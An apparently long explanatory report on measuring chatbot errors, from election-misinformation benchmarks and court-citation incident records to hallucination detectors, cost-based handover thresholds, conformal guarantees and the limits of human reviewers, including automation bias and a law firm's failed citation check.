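These figures are not error rates. The researchers point out that an open question can have several good answers, so one that differs from the reference may still be correct. The questions also covered programming, conversation and ethics as well as facts. ChatGPT's deviation of 79.6% in mathematics corresponds to an average rating of 1.8, which would be very surprising if the ratings measured correctness. It is more likely that raters marked down correct answers that were set out differently.

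The study is more useful as a lesson in method. Nearly 30,000 ratings can establish quite precisely what people thought of these answers, but they covered only 62 questions, 12 of them on professional knowledge. More raters can't show how a chatbot would do on other questions. The study also found that automatic measures of similarity between the answers and the references explained less than 2% of the variation in people's ratings, so a tester who used such a measure instead of hand scoring would have learned almost nothing about how people judged the answers.

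### Disputes over what counts as wrong

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, several groups tested chatbots on voting and politics, and their results differed widely. The Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, tested seven AI products for a nonprofit. In October, 13.9% of the products' answers about how and when to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead voters, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's reporting, adds that Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

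*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports error rates "as high as 48 percent" from a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides. That is the highest rate, not the average, and a whole guide has more room for mistakes than one answer about a deadline. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* puts the chance of a flawed answer about the midterms even higher, at 90%. It counts an answer as flawed if it contains a factual error, leans clearly towards one party or cites an outlet controlled by a foreign state.

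| Test | Questions | What counted against the chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, 2025 | News and current affairs | Any significant issue, including poor sourcing | 45% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Prompts built on false claims | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| Stanford HAI, February 2026 | Multiple choice on the day's news | Not choosing the right option | 4.4% (best chatbot) |
| Dewey Square Group, October 2026 | How and when to vote | Outdated or inaccurate information | 13.9% |
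| Forum AI, 2026 | The midterm elections | Error, partisan lean or state-controlled source | 90% |

The ranking of the chatbots also changes between tests. Claude had the lowest rate of false claims in NewsGuard's test of August 2025 but was among the worst on voting logistics in October 2026. The tests covered different versions of Claude and different skills. The first required rejecting forged news stories, while the second required knowing facts such as the registration deadline in Michigan, which Claude got wrong for one congressional district.

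Disputes over political questions are harder to settle than disputes over a deadline, which has an official answer. A 100-question test described by Issues & Insights (2026) includes a question on what portion of American households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty "on an average day". The answer key gives less than 1%, citing a government figure of 0.19%. That follows from the wording, but surveys of whether a family had trouble affording food at any time in the past year give much higher figures. A chatbot that gave one of those figures in reply to a more loosely worded question would not be spreading a falsehood. The test also compares falsehoods from the left with falsehoods from the right, so its result depends on which claims its writers chose from each side.

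OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings on voting that NPR reported, while Microsoft and Meta gave only general statements. Such disputes are much easier to judge if the tester has published every question, the full answer, the date and the source used for marking. The publication of benchmark answers is therefore one of the best features of Full Fact's project. A second scorer who doesn't know which chatbot wrote the answer would also help.

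### The app, the interface and the fix

Testers can reach a model through its public app or through a programming interface (API), which lets their software send questions to the model. The API makes it easy to ask thousands of questions, but its answers may differ from the app's. The app may search the web by default, add the company's instructions to every question or switch to a smaller model when a user reaches a limit. An error found through the API may therefore not appear in the app, and vice versa.

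Aledhari and colleagues used the ordinary web versions for this reason. They acknowledge the drawback that the results reflect the surrounding software as well as the model. This combination is the right thing to measure for someone who wants to know what the public is told. A tester who has to use the API can put a sample of the same questions to the app and report how often the answers differ.

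If testers publish their questions, a developer can correct those answers one by one. The developer may also easily recognise someone who sends the same 22 questions every day. The chatbot could then score perfectly on the test without improving at anything else. A simple check is to ask related questions. If Claude now gives the right deadline for Michigan's 4th congressional district, the tester can ask about the 5th and a few districts in other states.

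NewsGuard largely avoids this problem by using new claims, but this makes its trend hard to interpret. A tester can get some of both advantages by keeping one set of questions private and unchanged to measure the trend, and publishing another set that it replaces for each round of testing.

### Counting incidents

Outsiders can also collect errors that have already caused trouble in real use, which benchmarks can't capture. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases involving material that AI made up, most often citations of decisions that don't exist.

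The number of entries is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many court documents lawyers and litigants wrote with AI. Nor does the database include inventions that nobody noticed. The count is roughly

recorded cases = documents written with AI × share with an invention × share of those noticed and recorded

Suppose that in one year people file 10,000 documents written with AI, 5% contain an invented citation, and courts notice a fifth of those, or 100 cases. The next year people file 100,000 such documents, only 1% contain an invented citation, and courts still notice a fifth. The count doubles to 200, although each document is only a fifth as likely to contain an invented citation. The count could also rise because judges checked citations more carefully, even if the chatbots' output had not changed.

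A low count of reported incidents is just as hard to interpret. Courts are unusually likely to expose invented sources because opponents have a reason to look up every case and judges record what happened. A patient who takes a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice may never learn that the advice was wrong, so a short list of medical incidents would be poor evidence that medical answers are safe.

Incident records are very useful for deciding what to test. Liu and colleagues, for example, based their 92 legal drafting tasks on real filings that contained material invented by AI. To find out what share of court filings contain invented citations, including any that no judge had noticed, a researcher would have to draw a random sample of filings, say 1,000 from one year, and look up every citation. This would not give the rate for filings written with AI unless the lawyers also said which ones those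 were.

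## Deciding which answers go to a person

Outside tests and incident records describe errors that a chatbot has already made. The company that runs the chatbot can also try to intercept a doubtful answer by passing the question or the draft answer to a member of staff, which is called a handover. Software scores how doubtful each answer is and sends any answer that scores above a threshold to a suitable reviewer.

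The doubt score matters most, because reviewers can't correct an answer that isn't sent to them. Researchers usually grade these scores by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

### Asking the model how sure it is

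The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own confidence. The company instructs the model to include a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer, and sends answers with low scores to a person.

Two models can state the same confidence but differ in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models read values off charts and state their confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.3%. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which put 200 questions to 15 models, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

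Overconfidence alone would be fairly easy to correct. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's stated chances of solving 87 open mathematical problems with its results. The chances were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the problems it did solve, with an AUROC of 0.714. A company can keep a ranking like this and replace the stated chances with measured error rates. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% are wrong 12% of the time in tests, the software can treat "95%" as a 12% risk of error.

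Using a chatbot's stated confidence to choose which answers a person reviews doesn't work if a different wording of the request produces a different ranking. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tried three formats on five small Qwen2.5 models: a number from 0 to 100, a choice of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer and a 2-point penalty for a wrong one. The correlations between the formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 87% of their responses, yet they passed on about a quarter of those questions when they had the option, even though under that scoring a model should answer whenever it is more than 67% sure. Newer models may be more consistent,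 but a company should test the exact wording it plans to use.

### Comparing repeated answers

Another signal is whether the model gives the same answer when software asks the same question several times. A model that is guessing will often guess differently each time. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It works in three steps:

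1. The software collects several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. A language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "1932" and "It opened in 1932" count as one meaning.
3. The software calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

The formula for the last step is

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group and Σ means adding up over all the groups. Suppose that, of ten answers about when a bridge opened, seven give 1932, two give 1934 and one gives 1923. The entropy is

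−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The entropy is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 is 0. Ten different answers would give the maximum entropy of 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and question sets. Those models are long out of date, but the method still performs about as well on short trivia questions. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues measured 0.75 to 0.88 for four small models in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026). The method does worse on harder questions. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reported 0.82 on trivia but 0.64 on MMLU, a set of exam questions, for one Qwen model. Ghosh and colleagues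 found that agreement between ten answers separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well as stated confidence did, though generating ten answers costs roughly ten times as much as generating one.

The grouping step can go wrong. One model in the 2024 study correctly dated the launch of a television service to 1998, but some of its answers gave the full date and others only the year. The software put these in separate groups and therefore flagged a correct answer.

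A more serious weakness is that semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. If the bridge opened in 1932 but all ten answers say 1934, the entropy is 0, the same as if all ten were right. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not cover such errors, and they are not rare. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) found that a small Llama model gave identical output all ten times for about 12% of its hallucinations. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reported that on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in 28% of cases for everyone who ran the test.

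Some of this agreement is superficial, because GPQA is multiple choice and a model may favour a particular letter. When the researchers shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer on only 56% of the questions. Varying the question, as described earlier for benchmarks, can therefore expose some repeated errors. Li and colleagues instead trained models to vary their answers more, which raised the AUROC on trivia from 0.73 to as much as 0.84 for one model.

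Long answers cause a further problem because one invention can lead to others. A model that has made up a degree for somebody may then make up a university and a year to fit. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested four small Qwen models and found that semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for inventions that directly followed another than for the first in a run. These later inventions were nearly four times as common, so semantic entropy gave a weaker signal for most of the errors.

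### Reading the model's internal state

As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, known as a probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany errors. The probe adds little computation, since the model produces the activations anyway.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. To create training examples, the researchers had Claude search the web and label each detail as supported or not. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. When each method's threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine details, the probe caught 72% of the invented ones and semantic entropy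 caught 39%.

The labels behind these figures contain errors. When the researchers planted mistakes in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling method found 81% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The probes also focus on single details, so they may miss a sentence that falsely links two real people.

Other published results for probes look better than they are. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 on the HaluEval test set. But in *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) got 0.98 on HaluEval with a program that only compares the wording of the answers and uses no data from inside a model. A near-perfect score on HaluEval may therefore reflect how the false answers were written.

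When Hussain and Kantarcioglu controlled for such clues, most of the 22 detectors they tested did little better than chance. Trained probes still worked on HaluBench, where models write their own answers. On RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied documents and experts mark the results, all 22 detectors performed close to chance.

| Signal | Test | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Open mathematical problems | 0.71 | Khaitan and colleagues |
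| Semantic entropy | Short trivia questions, four small models | 0.75–0.88 | Phillips and colleagues |
| Semantic entropy | Details in long answers, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | Obeso and colleagues |
| Trained probe | Details in long answers, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 | Obeso and colleagues |
| Trained probe | HaluBench, average of 12 models | 0.88 | Hussain and Kantarcioglu |
| All 22 detectors | Answers based on supplied documents | 0.43–0.57 | Hussain and Kantarcioglu |

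Nearly all of these models are small or old, because probes require access to activations. A company that uses a model such as Claude or GPT through an API can't read its activations, so it has to use a signal based on the text.

### Checking sources and setting fixed rules

When a chatbot answers from documents, a judge model can check the draft against those documents, but it may accept a plausible draft too readily. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by hiding the draft from the checker. One model turns each claim in the draft into a question, and another answers it from the documents alone. If a draft says that a contract has a cancellation fee of £150, the checker receives only the contract and the question "What is the cancellation fee?" An answer of £75 would show that the checker and the draft disagree.

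Li, Zhang and colleagues developed MARCH to train models, but a company could use the same disagreement to decide which answers to send to a person. This method can catch an error that the chatbot repeats every time, which semantic entropy can't. It misses mistakes in the documents themselves and correct figures given in answer to the wrong question, as happened with the Indian mutual funds.

A fixed topic rule sends every question on a given topic to a person, regardless of the chatbot's answer. In the earlier pharmacy example, 5% of questions were about doses, and the chatbot got 8% of those wrong but only 1% of the rest. Sending every dose question to a pharmacist would catch about 30% of all errors. The rule works even when the chatbot gives a wrong answer with high confidence, and staff can easily understand it.

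However, the software has to recognise the topic, and it may miss a parent's message such as "my toddler has swallowed two of the pink ones", which doesn't mention a dose or a medicine. Topic rules also hand over questions that the chatbot would have answered correctly. In the pharmacy's case, these were 92% of the questions handed over. Topic rules are best for subjects where an error would do serious harm, with a doubt score for everything else.

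### How many answers to send automatically

A stricter threshold sends more answers to a person, and fewer errors reach users. Researchers describe this trade-off with coverage, the share of questions the chatbot answers without a person, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers.

Suppose a company has people mark 1,000 test answers, 100 of which are wrong, and sorts them by doubt score. The table shows what would happen if it sent only the answers with the lowest scores straight to customers and had staff review the rest. For the last column, suppose also that a review costs £2, an error sent to a customer costs £40, and reviewers correct every error they receive.

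| Answers sent without review | Errors among them | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | £2,000 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.0% | £1,680 |
| 400 | 8 | 2.0% | £1,520 |
| 600 | 20 | 3.3% | £1,600 |
| 800 | 50 | 6.3% | £2,400 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | £4,000 |

The company could send 900 answers without an error if the score were perfect, but a useless score would leave the error rate at about 10% no matter how few answers the company sent.

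Real detectors can be far from perfect. Obeso and colleagues made Llama 3.3 70B stop and abstain whenever their probe detected a likely invention. On SimpleQA, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers, and they concluded that the method was not yet practical. Sending those questions to a person would preserve the correct answers, but someone would have to review them.

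A signal may also be unable to reach a low error rate. Phillips and colleagues found that entropy-based scores could not bring one small model's error rate on biomedical questions below 15% unless the model answered hardly any of them. Some wrong answers had the lowest possible entropy, so no threshold could remove them without also removing the right answers with the same score. Adding a probe trained to predict correctness lowered the minimum error rate. The combination generally worked better than entropy alone because the two signals were only moderately correlated.

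AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, because it averages over all thresholds. A company that needs an error rate below 1% should look at the detector's performance at that error rate.

### Setting the threshold from costs

The costs of errors and reviews determine where the threshold should be. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *H* the harm if a wrong answer goes out, and *C* the cost of a review. Sending the answer has an expected cost of *pH*, while handing it over costs *C*. The company should therefore hand over an answer when

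*pH* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*

If a review costs £2 and an error causes £40 of harm, the threshold is 5%. In the table, the second 200 answers include 6 errors (3%) and the third 200 include 12 (6%), so the company should send the first 400 without review and have a person check the rest. This option also has the lowest total cost in the table.

If a wrong answer did £10,000 of harm, the threshold would be 0.02%. No current detector can show that an answer's chance of being wrong is that low, so every question with this much at stake should go to a person. This is the argument for using a fixed rule based on topic.

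The formula assumes that review always removes the error. If reviewers catch only a share *r* of the errors they receive, the threshold rises to *C*/(*rH*), because each review prevents less harm. *C* should also include the cost of making the customer wait.

The company has to use marked answers to convert doubt scores into error rates, because the rule needs a realistic probability and not just a good ranking. The score must also distinguish between answers. Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence looked well calibrated mainly because the adjusted figures stayed close to the average. If a chatbot has a 2% error rate, a score that put the risk of every answer at 2% would be perfectly calibrated, but the company would have to send every answer to a person or none.

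### Conformal methods

A threshold that just meets its target on test questions may miss it on new ones by chance. Conformal methods choose the threshold with an allowance for this and give a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a company wants to miss at most 10% of wrong answers:

1. It has people mark a random sample of past answers and keeps the *n* wrong ones.
2. It sorts these by doubt score, from lowest to highest.
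3. It multiplies *n* + 1 by 10% and rounds down to get a whole number *k*.
4. It sets the threshold at the *k*th lowest score and hands over every new answer with that score or higher.

With 199 wrong answers, *k* is 20. A new wrong answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It goes unreviewed only if it falls in one of the lowest 20, which has a 10% chance of happening.

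The guarantee holds for any doubt score, but with a poor score the company may have to hand far more answers to a person. If 12% of the wrong answers have a semantic entropy of 0, as with the repeated errors that Li, Dai and Li found, then about 24 of the 199 are at 0, including the 20th. The threshold is therefore 0, and the company has to hand over every answer.

A related method limits the share of all questions that end in an unreviewed wrong answer. The company sends as many answers as it can while keeping

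(errors sent + 1) / (marked answers + 1)

at or below its target. In the table above, a target of 1% would allow it to send 400 answers, because 9/1,001 is 0.9%, but not 600, because 21/1,001 is 2.1%. The target applies to all questions. Among the 400 answers sent, 2% are wrong.

These guarantees depend on new questions resembling the old ones. Formally, the old and new questions must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new product, a flu outbreak or an update to the model can break this assumption, and the formula does not detect this. The company therefore needs to recalibrate with recent conversations, and should do so whenever it changes the model.

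The guarantee is also an average, so a system that misses 10% of errors overall could miss 5% of those about bills and 40% of those about medicines. Setting a separate threshold for each topic fixes this, but only if the company has enough marked errors in each. If a topic has fewer than nine, *k* is zero for a 10% target, and the only safe choice is to send every answer on that topic to a person.

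### The reviewers' workload

Even a fairly good detector can create an enormous amount of work when errors are rare. Take a service that gives 100,000 answers a day, 2% of them wrong, with a detector that catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 10% of correct ones:

| | Answers | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Correct | 98,000 | 9,800 | 88,200 |
| Total | 100,000 | 11,400 | 88,600 |

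Only 14% of the 11,400 answers flagged each day are wrong. At five minutes each, reviewing them all takes 950 hours a day, or about 160 people each doing six hours of reviews. Reviewers spend an average of 36 minutes for each wrong answer they receive. Another 400 wrong answers go out unflagged.

These assumptions are somewhat generous for long answers, since the best probe tested by Obeso and colleagues caught 72% of invented details at the same false-alarm rate. The probe caught 95% on short trivia questions.

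Reducing false alarms saves the most work, because they make up most of the flags. If a higher threshold caught only 60% of errors and flagged 5% of correct answers, reviewers would spend 508 hours on 6,100 flags, but 800 errors would go out unflagged instead of 400.

A second automatic check may be a better option. Suppose a slower check compares only the 11,400 flagged answers with source documents, confirms 90% of the real errors and clears 80% of the false alarms. Reviewers would then receive 3,400 answers, 42% of them wrong, and their work would fall to 283 hours. The second check would wrongly clear 160 errors. It would also help less if it tended to make the same mistakes as the first.

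Many companies would not have enough reviewers even for that. If staff can review 4,800 answers a day and the detector flags 11,400, the queue grows by 6,600 a day under a fixed threshold. The company should instead review the 4,800 most doubtful answers, or raise the threshold as the queue grows. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this problem. Its method sorts answers into levels by how closely the chatbot's repeated answers to the same question agree. It then estimates the accuracy of each level as results come in, so the agreement measure doesn't have to be calibrated in advance.

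### Review before sending, review afterwards or a full transfer

The company also has to decide what happens to the customer while a person looks at the answer.

In review before sending, the chatbot holds its draft until someone approves or corrects it. Of the three arrangements, only this one can stop a wrong answer in the draft from reaching the customer while still using the chatbot's work. However, it would also delay correct answers to 9,800 customers a day in the example above. Review before sending suits work that nobody expects within seconds, such as a legal memo or a reply to a written complaint. It also suits questions where a wrong answer could do immediate harm, provided that the wait itself isn't dangerous.

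When a person reviews answers after they are sent, the customer gets the answer immediately and a correction later if it was wrong. This is reasonable for errors that take time to do harm. For example, an energy supplier that quotes the wrong tariff can write to the customer the next day, before she has switched. But a correction is no use to someone who has already taken the wrong dose, and the company can't send one to an anonymous visitor who has closed the page.

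A person can take over the whole conversation from the chatbot. Such a transfer is the best choice when the problem is in the question, for example because the customer has left out a detail that changes the answer. It also makes sense after several turns, because approving only the latest draft would leave any earlier mistakes uncorrected. A transfer takes longer than a review. At fifteen minutes each, transfers for all 11,400 flagged cases would take 2,850 hours a day.

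One company may need to involve people in three ways. A pharmacy could transfer questions about children's doses to a pharmacist, hold doubtful answers about side effects for review, and check answers about opening hours after they are sent. When no staff are available, the chatbot should decline the riskiest questions and tell the customer where to get urgent help.

Sánchez argues that every claim should come with a "receipt", a trace to the specific evidence behind it, because a person can check it before signing. A useful handover would therefore include the conversation, the source passages and the reason for the flag, as well as the draft. If the flag came from a blind check of the contract, the reviewer should see both fees, £150 and £75, and the clause that shows which is right.

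## Whether reviewers catch the errors

A reviewer who has the draft, the sources and the reason it was flagged can still approve a wrong answer. A company has to measure its reviewers' error rate to know how many wrong answers its customers receive.

Let *e* be the chatbot's error share, *d* the share of wrong answers that the software sends to reviewers, and *r* the share of those that the reviewers catch and correct. The share of wrong answers that still go out is then

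*e*(1 − *dr*)

In the service described earlier, the chatbot got 2% of its 100,000 daily answers wrong, and the detector flagged 80% of those errors. Perfect reviewers would still leave the 400 wrong answers a day that the detector missed. Reviewers who caught three-quarters of the flagged errors would leave 800. Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they turned 2% of the 9,800 correct answers in their queue into wrong ones, they would add another 196 a day.

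### Automation bias

Reviewers may miss errors because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists studied it in cockpits and hospitals long before chatbots existed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who rely on an automated system overlook problems it fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice. Researchers call the first an error of omission, as when a pilot overlooks a fault because no warning light came on, and the second an error of commission, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong drug because the software recommended it.

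A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey covered aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the review attributed over-reliance on machines to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks put less effort into the one a machine seems to be handling well. If that is right, telling reviewers to be careful will help less than giving them enough time.

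*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that people can also trust a machine too little, often because it raises too many false alarms. In the example above, most of the flagged answers were correct, so reviewers could easily start to ignore the flags.

Experts seem less prone to automation bias when they do their own kind of work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine experiments that showed automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave them jobs they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four experiments without the bias gave experts realistic tasks. When experts did show the bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker.

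These experiments differ in other ways too, so expertise may not explain the whole gap. People who earn a few cents per task have reason to hurry, however much they know. A qualified pharmacist with a quota of drafts to approve by noon could also rush.

### Fluent answers and knowledgeable readers

People who know a subject can still be impressed by good prose. In *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination* (2026), researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands showed chatbot conversations to people who had passed a quiz on the subject. The conversations were either fluent or plain, and either correct or false. Participants rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that was correct, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

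The participants may still have noticed the errors. The fluent chatbot's better style may have cancelled out the plain one's better accuracy in the ratings, and someone can also spot a mistake and still give a good rating. The finding is most relevant to companies that use customer ratings as a sign of accuracy, because a friendlier writing style could keep the ratings steady while the error rate rose.

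Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar also found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (reported in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that a warm manner made people more likely to agree with incorrect answers. A company could reduce the influence of tone by showing reviewers a bare list of the draft's claims before the polished version.

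### When AI help makes checking worse

A company might also give its reviewers a second model that explains whether a claim is true. Si and colleagues tested this kind of help in 2024 by asking 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. The crowdworkers were faster with a language model's explanations than with passages from a search engine, and about as accurate, but they relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) summarize this result in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, writing that the model's help improved people's checking except when the model was convincingly wrong, when it made their checking worse.

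The value of such help therefore depends on how often the second model recognizes the chatbot's errors. Suppose a reviewer alone catches 70% of errors. With help, she catches 90% of the errors that the second model flags but only 40% of those it marks as correct. The help then improves her reviewing only if the second model flags more than 60% of the errors. It could easily flag fewer if the two models make the same mistakes.

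In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants estimated which of two answers was right, interacted with a language model and then estimated again. They tended to move towards the model's guess. There was no evidence that they ended up more accurate than the model alone. Showing them the model's arguments for both answers did not make them more accurate.

The model was a version of GPT-3.5, which is very old. A current model would be right more often, but its mistakes might be more persuasive. The experiment still raises the possibility that a person with a model is no more accurate than the model alone, in which case a company that pays for reviewers would not get fewer errors.

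### A law firm's failed check

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious law firms, had several safeguards against invented citations but still included some in an emergency motion it filed on April 9, 2026, in the US bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. The motion also misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Lawyers at the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out the errors.

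On April 18 Andrew Dietderich, a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, apologised to the judge in a letter that listed the firm's safeguards. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) quotes and summarises it. The firm had a policy on AI, two compulsory training modules whose completion it tracked, an office manual with the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything", and a general procedure for reviewing legal citations.

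According to the letter, the people who prepared the motion did not follow the AI policy, and the citation review then missed both the AI's errors and others that seemed to be at least partly manual. The firm had to make roughly 40 corrections to the motion and related papers. Some page and volume numbers were wrong, and some quotations did not appear in the cases cited.

Better training might have persuaded the lawyers to follow the AI policy, but it would not necessarily have fixed the citation review. That depends on whether the reviewers opened every cited case, how much time they had, and whether they knew that AI had helped to write the motion. In the Above the Law article, Joe Patrice suggests that lawyers edit a document more lightly if it already looks finished when they first see it. This is plausible and fits the research on automation bias, but the rush to file an emergency motion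 could also explain why the review failed.

The opposing lawyers had a strong reason to look for mistakes, while Sullivan & Cromwell's own reviewers probably expected to find few. The firm later reviewed all its filings in the case again and found no other errors that it believed came from AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). That result would be more reassuring if the firm knew what share of errors such a review catches.

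Errors can also get through because no one reviews the document. In 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, issued rulings with AI-generated errors. FedScoop reports that both said the drafts had appeared on the court's docket before the usual reviews. Neals wrote in a letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. He responded by putting a previously verbal ban into writing. Software that blocks publication until a named reviewer has approved the document would be more dependable.

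### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

The effect also occurs among experts. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added mammograms with known results to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When half of the images in a set showed cancer, they missed 12%.

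Reviewers who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner. They also want stronger evidence before they raise an alarm, because "nothing wrong" has nearly always been the right verdict. Both tendencies apply to reading a chatbot's answers, although the exact percentages may not carry over because searching an image is a different task.

This is less of a problem with flagged answers, because about one in seven of them is wrong in the example above. The 88,600 unflagged answers contain only 400 errors, or about one in 220. A reviewer who spent six hours a day checking a random sample of them, at five minutes each, would see an error about every three days. If she approved everything without reading it, her verdicts would be right 99.5% of the time.

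Review may therefore remove a smaller share of the errors as chatbots improve. Suppose reviewers check every answer and miss 12% of the errors when 10% of the answers are wrong, but 30% of the errors when 1% are wrong. After review, the error rates would be 1.2% and 0.3%. The worse chatbot's error rate would then be four times the better one's, compared with ten times before review.

### Making errors easier to catch

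Showing reviewers the source for each claim is probably the most useful change, if it makes checking quick. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can quickly check a claim against the relevant clause of a contract, but a link to all sixty pages leaves them to search for that clause. Müller and colleagues point out that a citation is easier to display than to verify. Si and colleagues' experiment also supports showing passages, because adding the model's explanations to them brought no further benefit.

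But a single passage can mislead the reviewer, for example if a later amendment changed a fee, so the reviewer also needs access to the whole contract and enough time to search it.

Reviewers could also answer the question before seeing the draft. For example, a pharmacist could read a customer's question, look up the dose and enter it before seeing the chatbot's figure. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. But the participants in *Confirmation bias* also gave an estimate first, and they still moved towards the model's guess. It would therefore be safer for the software to save the pharmacist's answer and send any disagreement to a second person, so that she can't change her answer unnoticed. This takes longer than reading a draft, so it suits short answers that could do serious harm, such as doses.

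Highlighting doubtful passages is riskier, because it can lead reviewers to overlook errors that are not highlighted. In an answer with 50 details, five of them invented, a detector as good as the best probe tested by Obeso and colleagues would highlight three or four of the invented details, along with four or five genuine ones. A reviewer who read only the highlighted passages would save a lot of time but would typically miss at least one invented detail. Highlights are better used as a guide to what to check first, and a company should test whether reviewers who use them catch fewer of the errors that are not highlighted.

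The case for limiting workload rests mostly on the research about attention, but a company can at least check whether its targets are realistic. If a proper review takes five minutes, a reviewer can do 72 in six hours, so a target of 144 means half of the checking won't happen. The company can also use time records to find approvals that were too fast to have involved much checking, such as a ten-second approval of a draft with eight citations.

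A second reviewer helps less than one might expect. If two people each catch 70% of errors independently, together they catch 91%. But suppose that a fifth of the errors are too subtle for either to catch, and that each catches 87.5% of the rest. Each still catches 70% overall, but together they catch only 79%. The second reviewer helps even less if she can see that the first has already approved the draft. She may be more useful doing a different job, such as opening every citation while the first reviewer checks the figures.

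### Planting known errors

A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in their queue. Airport security does something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. The company takes answers that it knows to be correct, changes a detail in each and mixes them with the real drafts. It must also make sure that no planted error ever reaches a customer. The catch rate is then

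planted errors caught / planted errors reviewed

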